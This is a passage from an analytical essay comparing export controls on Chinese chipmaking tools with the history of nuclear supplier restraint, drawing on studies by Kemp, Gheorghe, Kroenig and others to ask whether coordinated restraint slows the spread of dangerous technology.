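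A factory also needs time to make a new tool reliable. Leading factories usually take 18 to 24 months to approve a new etching or deposition tool for production. Tom's Hardware quotes the head of the Chinese toolmaker AMEC saying that even the largest foreign makers' new systems need two to three years of tuning. If lithography takes as long, a machine delivered at the end of 2026 would contribute little to production before 2028 or 2029.

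China's EUV programme is further behind. More than 3,000 researchers reportedly work on it. A prototype in Shenzhen has produced EUV light since early 2025 but had not printed a chip by August 2026. The government wants chips from it by 2028, but people familiar with the work think 2030 is more realistic.

### Plans that predated the controls

China decided to build its own chipmaking tools well before the United States restricted them in October 2022. The government launched the Made in China 2025 industrial plan in 2015, and the second phase of its national chip fund invested heavily in toolmakers. A 2025 analysis by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes some of these efforts. Tsinghua University's holding company and the city of Tianjin founded Hwatsing, which makes polishing tools, in 2013. In 2016 the Chinese investor Beijing E-Town bought Mattson, an American maker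 of tools that strip light-sensitive coating from wafers.

Funding alone had won domestic toolmakers few customers. In 2021, six years into the plan, they still had less than a tenth of the Chinese market. China's share of world sales of polishing tools then jumped from 1.5 per cent in 2022 to almost 11 per cent in 2023, and Hwatsing accounted for nearly all of it. The timing suggests that the controls pushed Chinese factories to switch to domestic tools. But the factories were also buying more equipment of every kind, and that growth alone would have given Chinese toolmakers a somewhat larger share of world sales.

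CSET concludes that the controls accelerated a policy already under way, and the industry insiders quoted by Yicai Global agree. No one knows how much of the growth would have happened anyway, because no comparable Chinese industry had the same subsidies without the controls.

### Whether continued sales keep a buyer dependent

If restraint speeds up substitution, continued sales might slow it down. Nvidia makes this argument for selling chips to China, and opponents of the MATCH Act make it for lithography machines. Comments from Chinese industry figures give it some support. In May 2026 AMEC's Gerald Yin complained that Chinese factories still chose foreign tools out of habit, and SMIC's founder, Richard Chang, said domestic tools could not improve without trials on real production lines. Yin had a commercial interest because AMEC sells tools, but both comments match the argument's prediction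 that factories have little reason to help local firms improve their machines when they can buy proven foreign ones.

Comparing different tools gives the argument less support. American firms have kept selling etching and deposition tools to China, and three of them earned $19 billion there in their 2025 financial years, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmakers made record profit in 2025, despite slipping margins*. Yet Chinese toolmakers have gained much more in etching and deposition than in lithography, where the Dutch have refused to sell China the best machines since 2019. How hard a tool is to make seems to matter more than whether a foreign firm will sell it.

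The argument works better for things a buyer uses up. A reactor eventually stops without fuel, so a fuel supplier keeps its influence for as long as it keeps selling. A chipmaking machine lasts for years, and after the sale its buyer depends on the seller mainly for parts and repairs. That might be a reason to refuse new machines while continuing to service old ones. Critics of a servicing ban warn that Chinese firms would respond by taking ASML's machines apart to copy them. IO+ reports that John Moolenaar, who chairs the House China committee, told a Dutch newspaper that China would use the machines to build a rival industry anyway. If he is right, continued sales somewhat delay that industry but give the buyer years of production.

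Brazil is an awkward case for the dependence argument because it built its own enrichment technology while West Germany was still willing to sell. From the late 1970s the Brazilian navy developed centrifuges in a secret programme without inspectors, and in 1987 the government announced that Brazil had enriched uranium. A better German process might have reduced Brazil's interest in a second programme, but it would not have given the armed forces an uninspected plant. Cleary concludes from this case that putting pressure on exporters is not a definitive solution.

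### Kemp's argument about simple centrifuges

Kemp (2014), in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, argues that export controls can no longer stop most states from enriching uranium. The basic gas centrifuge dates from the 1960s, and Kemp thinks nearly every state could now build one without foreign help or controlled materials. He draws on the history of centrifuge development in twenty countries and on formerly secret American and British studies. Fourteen countries succeeded with minimal technical resources and staff, according to Nextgov's *Expert* (2014).

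He also estimates that a handful of engineers and a few dozen technicians could build a plant that makes enough uranium for one bomb a year, perhaps for as little as $20 million (quoted in Milan, 2025, *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons*). The plant would fit in a school cafeteria and run on one diesel generator, so it would be very hard to find.

Such a plant would not be commercially viable. Early centrifuges did one separative work unit a year or less, while Urenco's best were approaching 100 by 2004, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Tracking the technology*. But a bomb takes only about 5,000 units, so a few thousand poor machines are enough. Training advanced AI takes large numbers of chips, and making them with poor machines is very expensive, so Kemp's argument applies only partly to chipmaking.

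Kemp grants one exception, telling MIT News in *3 Questions* that a state must still be able to run a research programme and that Libya and possibly Iraq seem to have failed to do so. He accepts that technology controls can worsen such weaknesses.

Another reply is that a technology can be within a state's reach and still take a long time to master. Iran obtained centrifuge designs and parts from Khan's network in 1987 but did not announce until 2006 that it had enriched uranium for reactor fuel. Kemp could answer that poor management, not export controls, caused the delay. The two causes are hard to separate, since a badly run programme suffers more from missing parts.

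Controls can also help reveal a programme. Pakistan and Iran both bought parts abroad, presumably because it was quicker than making everything at home, and Britain learned of Pakistan's plans partly through Pakistani orders for inverters. A state that took Kemp's route and made everything itself would avoid this risk, but it would lose the time saved by buying abroad.

Peter Jenkins, a former British ambassador to the IAEA, praised Kemp's research in *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation* but doubted that one article would settle the question. He wrote that American specialists have disagreed since 1945 about whether to restrict the technology or address states' reasons for wanting weapons. Kemp favours addressing those reasons by reducing the threats that states face and the prestige that weapons bring. Suppliers could do that and still refuse to sell enrichment plants, which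 make far more material than a plant small enough to fit in a cafeteria.

### When a former buyer becomes a supplier

A buyer that has learned to make a withheld input can sell it to others. Khan's network ordered more parts than Pakistan needed and offered the surplus abroad. Later it had parts made in other countries, including Malaysia. *The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation* (Wood, Glaser and Kemp, 2008) traces the technology from the Netherlands to Pakistan and on to Libya, Iran and North Korea. The network had been selling for about sixteen years when Western governments intercepted a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya in October 2003.

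The Nuclear Suppliers Group had little ability to stop this trade. Pakistan and Malaysia were not members, so they received no denial notices and had no duty to consult anyone before a sale. A state that has been refused an input may also see less harm in selling it, and so may resemble the fourth supplier in the model, whose harm of 2 is less than its profit share of 2.5.

The cost of admitting that supplier to the group depends on whether it can make a binding promise. If it could sign one that lapsed unless all four signed, a payment of just over 0.5 would persuade it. Without a binding promise, it could sell alone and gain 8, so the others would have to offer more than 8 or threaten an equally large penalty.

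In practice, supplier groups ask for evidence before they admit a new supplier. The Nuclear Suppliers Group considers whether a candidate can supply the listed goods, follows the group's guidelines, enforces export controls under its own law and has joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty or a similar treaty. Every member must agree to admit the candidate. Brazil opened its nuclear facilities to inspectors under a 1991 agreement with Argentina and the IAEA, and joined the group in 1996. India and Pakistan, both still outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty, applied in 2016 but have not been admitted.

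A new member also gets a veto, which gave Brazil more leverage in the dispute over enrichment sales. If suppliers admit a state because it has built what they refused to sell, other buyers may conclude that they can gain membership by building it too.

The United States, the Netherlands and Japan restrict chipmaking tools mainly to hold China back, so China has no reason to join them. It might join a separate arrangement to keep the tools from another country that worried all four governments. Without such an arrangement, any country that the Dutch refused could turn to China once Chinese firms had machines good enough to export.

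## Whether coordinated restraint has slowed the spread of dangerous technology

Seven of the ten states that have built nuclear weapons had done so by the end of 1974, the year before the Nuclear Suppliers Group first met. The later slowdown is the main evidence that coordinated restraint works, but it could have happened because fewer states wanted the bomb, or because the United States got better at dissuading them.

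### Counting suppliers and nuclear states

Gheorghe attributes the slowdown to changes in the nuclear market. Using dozens of interviews and documents from twenty archives, she identified who supplied each of the world's 774 research reactors, 671 power reactors and 254 enrichment and reprocessing plants. She then compared the numbers of suppliers and sales over time with the number of states that had or wanted nuclear weapons.

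According to one theory, great powers try to stop dangerous sales by organising suppliers into a cartel, which they can do only if they cooperate. The theory predicts that more states will acquire weapons when the great powers are bitter rivals, and that the fewest will when there is only one great power.

| Period | Great powers | New nuclear-armed states | New states per decade |
|---|---|---|---|
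| 1945–74 | Two, in intense rivalry | 7 | 2.3 |
| 1975–90 | Two, in milder rivalry | 2 | 1.3 |
| 1991–2014 | One | 1 | 0.4 |

North Korea was the only new nuclear state after 1990. South Africa gave up its weapons in the same period, so the number of nuclear states did not change.

The counts match the theory, but ten cases are very few. If new nuclear states had been equally likely to appear in any year from 1945 to 2014, there would be about an 8 per cent chance of seven or more of the ten appearing in the first thirty years. Some researchers do not count India as a nuclear-weapon state from its 1974 test, which India called peaceful. If they are right, only six states belong in the first period, and the chance of at least six is 22 per cent. The states with the strongest industries and the most powerful enemies probably built weapons first, so some slowdown was likely even without coordinated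 restraint.

Gheorghe's trade data are stronger evidence. Sales of enrichment and reprocessing plants fell steeply after 1975, although potential customers remained. She counts twelve states that were seeking nuclear weapons between 1975 and 1980 or were *hedgers*, states that have or want the means to build a weapon at short notice.

It is less clear that the Nuclear Suppliers Group's rules caused the fall. Gheorghe writes that members agreed to ban these sales after the Gulf War, but their guidelines still required only restraint. If members sold less than the rules allowed, something else must have held them back, such as American pressure or a lack of trusted buyers.

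### South Korea and Romania

Gheorghe tests the theory further with three case studies. Before the group existed, India got what it wanted by playing suppliers off against each other. South Korea and Romania tried the same and eventually failed.

South Korea began seeking the means to build a nuclear bomb in 1969, after President Nixon told allies to do more for their own defence. It asked Canada for heavy-water reactors and France for a reprocessing plant. The United States first proposed a multinational reprocessing centre. South Korean officials welcomed the idea because they hoped to use it in bargaining with France, so Washington turned to the suppliers instead. American intelligence had estimated that South Korea could have a weapon within ten years. After the French sale collapsed in 1976, South Korean scientists experimented with enrichment but could not make enough material, and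 the government had given up by 1981.

American pressure and compensation for France stopped the sale. Gheorghe credits the suppliers' cartel, but the group had only just agreed its guidelines, which would have let France sell the plant under inspection. The suppliers did coordinate, but the United States arranged this for a single case, and the buyer relied on the United States for its defence.

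Romania fits the theory less well. In the late 1960s Canada offered it such generous terms for reactors that the head of Canada's reactor company asked, "Are we that desperate?!" Romania agreed to buy five. In 1978 it bought *hot cells*, shielded chambers in which chemists can separate plutonium from spent fuel. A French company won the order by charging less and asking for weaker inspections than its American competitor. France had helped found the Nuclear Suppliers Group three years earlier, so a member was still competing by relaxing its conditions. Romanian scientists used the hot cells to separate plutonium in 1985.

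Romania abandoned its nuclear ambitions after its dictator, Nicolae Ceaușescu, fell in December 1989. Gheorghe argues that American influence over suppliers had made it virtually impossible to continue, but the change of government is at least as good an explanation. She also cites a 1996 trade report that more than 80 per cent of the programme's intended suppliers had left the nuclear business, so some of the scarcity had commercial causes.

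### A prediction that could separate the theories

In a review of Gheorghe's article, Early (2020) offers two other explanations for the same trends. International rules have accumulated since the Non-Proliferation Treaty, including regional nuclear-weapon-free zones and a 2004 Security Council resolution that obliges every country to control sensitive exports. Suppliers may also have learned from India's test which technologies were unsafe to share. A supplier that has learned this may refuse to export them even if its competitors would, so several such suppliers could hold back at the same time without making their restraint conditional on each other's.

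These explanations differ about the future. Gheorghe expects suppliers to compete again as China and Russia challenge the United States, whereas rules and lessons could survive that rivalry. Early suggests that a sharp rise in enrichment and reprocessing sales over the next 10 to 20 years would be decisive evidence for Gheorghe's theory. The Quincy Institute also argues that great-power rivalry is weakening the means of preventing new nuclear states from emerging.

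In 2019 Gheorghe predicted that Saudi Arabia would use the possibility of a Chinese offer to get easier terms from the United States and Russia. The American agreement of July 2026 fits that prediction, since it does not ban enrichment and its defenders pointed to Chinese and Russian competition. But nobody has yet supplied a plant. The United States also won an exemption for India in 2008, when by Gheorghe's account it had no great-power rival, so it may loosen rules for partners even without competition.

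Gheorghe's *Market of Doom* contrasts China, India and Israel, which exploited competition between nuclear suppliers, with Brazil and Iraq, which came later and faced suppliers acting together. Both later cases complicate the contrast, because West Germany was still willing to sell to Brazil and Iraq bought much of its programme abroad.

### Which states help others build the bomb

Restricting supply can slow the spread of nuclear weapons only if foreign help matters. Kroenig (2009), in *Importing the Bomb*, studied sensitive nuclear assistance, such as help with enrichment, reprocessing or weapon design. Three of the nine states that acquired nuclear weapons between 1945 and 2000 (Israel, China and Pakistan) had received such help. In a statistical analysis that controlled for other influences, he found that recipients were more likely to acquire weapons, as were states with more developed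 industry.

Foreign help can save a state years of trial and error. In 1958 Israel had little more than an atomic energy commission and a small research reactor. France then built it a large reactor and a reprocessing plant, gave it a weapon design and trained its scientists. By 1967 Israel had assembled its first weapon. Egypt asked the Soviet Union and China for help, but both refused, and Egypt never built a bomb.

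Gheorghe and Kroenig classify India differently. Gheorghe thinks the nuclear market contributed, to varying degrees, to eight states' weapons programmes. She treats India as the leading example of a state that got the bomb through that market, because it used a Canadian reactor and American reprocessing technology. Kroenig does not count India as a recipient of sensitive assistance. Estimates of how much proliferation suppliers could have prevented therefore depend partly on whether nominally civilian sales count as help to weapons programmes.

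*Exporting the Bomb* (Kroenig, 2009) examined the causes of this assistance and found that a state is less likely to help a country much weaker than itself, because a nuclear weapon would reduce the stronger state's power over the weaker one. A state is more likely to help if the two share an enemy, or if the superpowers have little means of pressuring the supplier. The Soviet Union, for example, lent China parts for enrichment and reprocessing plants between 1958 and 1960, partly because it feared an American attack on China.

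In the one-order model, a supplier that wants the buyer to have a weapon has a negative h. It will supply the input even without a profit, and other suppliers cannot persuade it to hold back by promising restraint themselves. After the United States persuaded France to cancel the reprocessing plant it was to supply to Pakistan, China gave Pakistan highly enriched uranium, enrichment technology and a bomb design between 1981 and 1986. China did not join the Nuclear Suppliers Group until 2004.

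Kroenig's results are about the effect of supply and the interests of individual suppliers. They do not test whether one supplier refuses because another does.

### Collusion between the superpowers

Coe and Vaynman (2015) come closer to testing reciprocity in *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime*. They ask why the United States and the Soviet Union began working together to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, when until well into the 1960s they had seen advantages in letting some of their allies have them.

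In one game-theoretic model, most states would rather give up nuclear weapons than live in a world where many states have them, so they join the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty willingly. The superpowers coerce the states that want weapons anyway, which is feasible only because there are so few of them. The superpowers must act together, partly to share the burden and partly so that neither can exploit the other's restraint.

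Coe and Vaynman also collected data on how the superpowers reacted when states stayed outside the treaty or broke it. The reactions supported the model's predictions. They conclude that the treaty and its enforcement substantially reduced proliferation, contrary to earlier studies.

The fear of exploitation gives each superpower a reason to make its restraint conditional. Joint pressure on a third state does not show that restraint was conditional, because each superpower could have had its own reasons for applying it. A better test is how each responded when the other relaxed its restraint. Moscow did not criticise India's 1974 test, and Washington set aside its objections to Pakistan's programme after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979. Yet Gheorghe quotes the nuclear analyst Mark Hibbs as saying that the two superpowers cooperated in the Nuclear Suppliers Group "without interruption"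 throughout the Cold War. Either each tolerated the other's lapses, or its restraint never depended on the other's. There was also less cooperation to interrupt, because the group held no full meetings between 1977 and 1991.

Three scholars raise other doubts in *Article Review Forum 68* (Maddux, 2017). Coe and Vaynman argue that the superpowers cooperated because of trouble with newly nuclear allies, France and China. The historian Leopoldo Nuti gives more weight to the Soviet Union's growing ability to strike the United States and its fear of a West German bomb. He also finds that the theory does not easily explain why a superpower opposed a country's nuclear programme at one time and overlooked it at another. Elisabeth Roehrlich asks how the theory explains earlier cooperation, such as the creation of the IAEA in the 1950s. Julia Macdonald asks whether a single superpower would keep enforcing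 the rules, and whether China would share the work.

Nuti's explanation is still compatible with reciprocity. Moscow wanted to prevent a West German bomb for its own reasons, but it needed Washington's cooperation because West Germany was an American ally.

### How violations affect later compliance

Kaplow's *State Compliance and the Track Record of International Institutions* tests whether states respond to how well others keep an agreement. In his theory, each state keeps its commitments only if it expects enough of the others to keep theirs, much like a supplier in an assurance game.

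States cannot see all violations, so they start with a guess about how well others are complying, based on the agreement's inspection and enforcement rules. They revise it as violations come to light or as years pass without any. Kaplow found strong support for this theory in data on violations of the nuclear non-proliferation regime. States were more likely to commit violations when the record of compliance was worse.

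This is the most direct statistical evidence for reciprocity, but a poor compliance record can encourage violations in two ways. A state may no longer want to hold back when others do not, which is reciprocity. Or it may cheat because it concludes that nobody will punish violations, even if it does not care what others do. A record with no violations is also ambiguous, because inspectors may have missed them.

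The regime centers on a promise not to acquire nuclear weapons, so the finding may not apply to suppliers. A similar study of suppliers would test whether a government was more likely to approve a sale after learning that another had undercut it. The Nuclear Suppliers Group's denial notices and consultation records would help, but they are confidential.

### Other reasons why few states have the bomb

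Each of the main explanations predicts something different, and each has cases that fit it badly.

| Explanation | What it predicts | A case that fits badly |
|---|---|---|
| Suppliers restrained themselves | States that want weapons cannot buy the plants | France sold Romania hot cells in 1978 |
| Fewer states wanted weapons | States stop trying even when they can buy | Twelve states were seeking weapons or hedging in 1975–80 |
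| Alliances protected states | Protected states do not build weapons | Britain and France built them as members of NATO |
| Threats and sanctions deterred states | States that depend on the United States give up | Pakistan continued after losing American aid |

These cases show only that no single explanation covers all of them, and the causes also affect one another. South Korea gave up its weapons program after it lost its foreign source of reprocessing technology, so restraint by suppliers may have reduced its demand for weapons. A lack of demand also makes restraint easy for suppliers. *The Power of the NPT* (Budjeryn 2016) raises a similar question about whether the treaty causes restraint or whether states join it after giving up weapons for other reasons.

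The effect of an alliance is also hard to isolate. Hal Brands, another contributor to the forum, asks how much American promises restrained front-line allies such as West Germany and South Korea, and how much the American troops stationed there did.

Threats and restraint may work best together. Gheorghe argues that sanctions are likely to fail if a buyer can still get enrichment or reprocessing technology elsewhere. The success rate of sanctions is a poor guide to their effect, because governments choose when to use them and, Kaplow (2015) argues, consider how likely punishment is to change a violator's behaviour. If governments mostly punish states that were likely to give way, sanctions will look more effective than they would be against a determined state.

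Bell (2023) attributes the success of American non-proliferation policy to the country's military, economic and nuclear power and to agreement at home, which made its promises more credible. This explanation overlaps with all the others because the United States offered the guarantees, threatened the sanctions and pressed suppliers. The United States strengthened several of these policies in the years after India's test, so their effects are difficult to separate by date. Only three states have acquired nuclear weapons since 1974, too few to estimate the effect of each policy.

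According to *The Role of Detection in Nuclear Non-Proliferation Regime*, participants in debates at the treaty's review conferences cite the number of nuclear-armed states as a measure of the treaty's health. That number doesn't reflect delays. If losing the French plant set Pakistan back by five years, suppliers achieved something even though Pakistan eventually got the bomb. Researchers could learn more from the number of attempted purchases, completed sales and years spent on each programme, although all three are hard to count when programmes are secret.

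### What evidence chip controls can provide

The broad American controls on chipmaking equipment are four years old and aimed mainly at China, so researchers cannot compare dozens of buyers over decades. They have to estimate instead what China would have bought and built without the controls.

Export restraint has most clearly slowed the spread of EUV lithography, since China cannot buy the machines and has only a prototype of its own. But ASML is the only seller, so this is evidence of what a sole supplier can achieve rather than what coordination adds.

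Evidence about tools with several suppliers is much weaker. Sales to restricted Chinese companies between 2022 and 2024 are consistent with other suppliers having replaced anywhere from none to all of the equipment that American firms withheld. ASML and Tokyo Electron sold enough extra equipment to replace all of it, but those extra sales could also have consisted entirely of equipment that American firms would not have supplied anyway.

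To see what researchers would need to measure, suppose a Chinese buyer would normally get 60 tools from American firms and 40 from Japanese firms, and that each group can replace half of what the other withholds.

| Who withholds | American tools | Japanese tools | Total | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 60 | 40 | 100 | 0 |
| United States only | 0 | 70 | 70 | 30 |
| Japan only | 80 | 0 | 80 | 20 |
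| Both | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |

Acting alone, one country would reduce supply by 30 tools and the other by 20, which adds up to 50. Acting together, they reduce it by 100, from 100 to zero. The extra 50 is the benefit of parallel restraint, because neither country's firms can replace what the other withholds. The total reduction alone does not show how much of it depended on both countries taking part.

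For some tools, three of these four situations have occurred. Both countries sold freely until October 2022, when the United States began restricting its sales, and Japan's controls took effect in July 2023. If Chinese purchases of Japanese tools rose during the roughly nine months when only the United States had restrictions and fell afterwards, the change would give a rough estimate of what Japan's participation added.

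The estimate could easily be too high. Chinese buyers knew by early 2023 that Japanese controls were coming and had reason to buy early, which would raise purchases before July and lower them afterwards. Toolmakers also often deliver months after an order. Researchers could compare controlled tools with uncontrolled ones to allow for general changes in demand, but some buyers switched to uncontrolled tools, as they did with ASML's older 1980i. Monthly shipment data by tool type and factory and records of licence decisions would help, but much of this information is confidential.

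Even a good estimate would not show whether the restraint was conditional. To learn that, researchers would need to see how other suppliers respond when one changes its policy for its own reasons. The closest example so far is the US decision to license Nvidia's H200 chips for sale to China. The Netherlands continued to withhold EUV machines afterward, which suggests that Dutch restraint on EUV does not depend on American restraint on chips. But the evidence is weak, because chips and chipmaking machines are different products and the Netherlands was under American pressure throughout.
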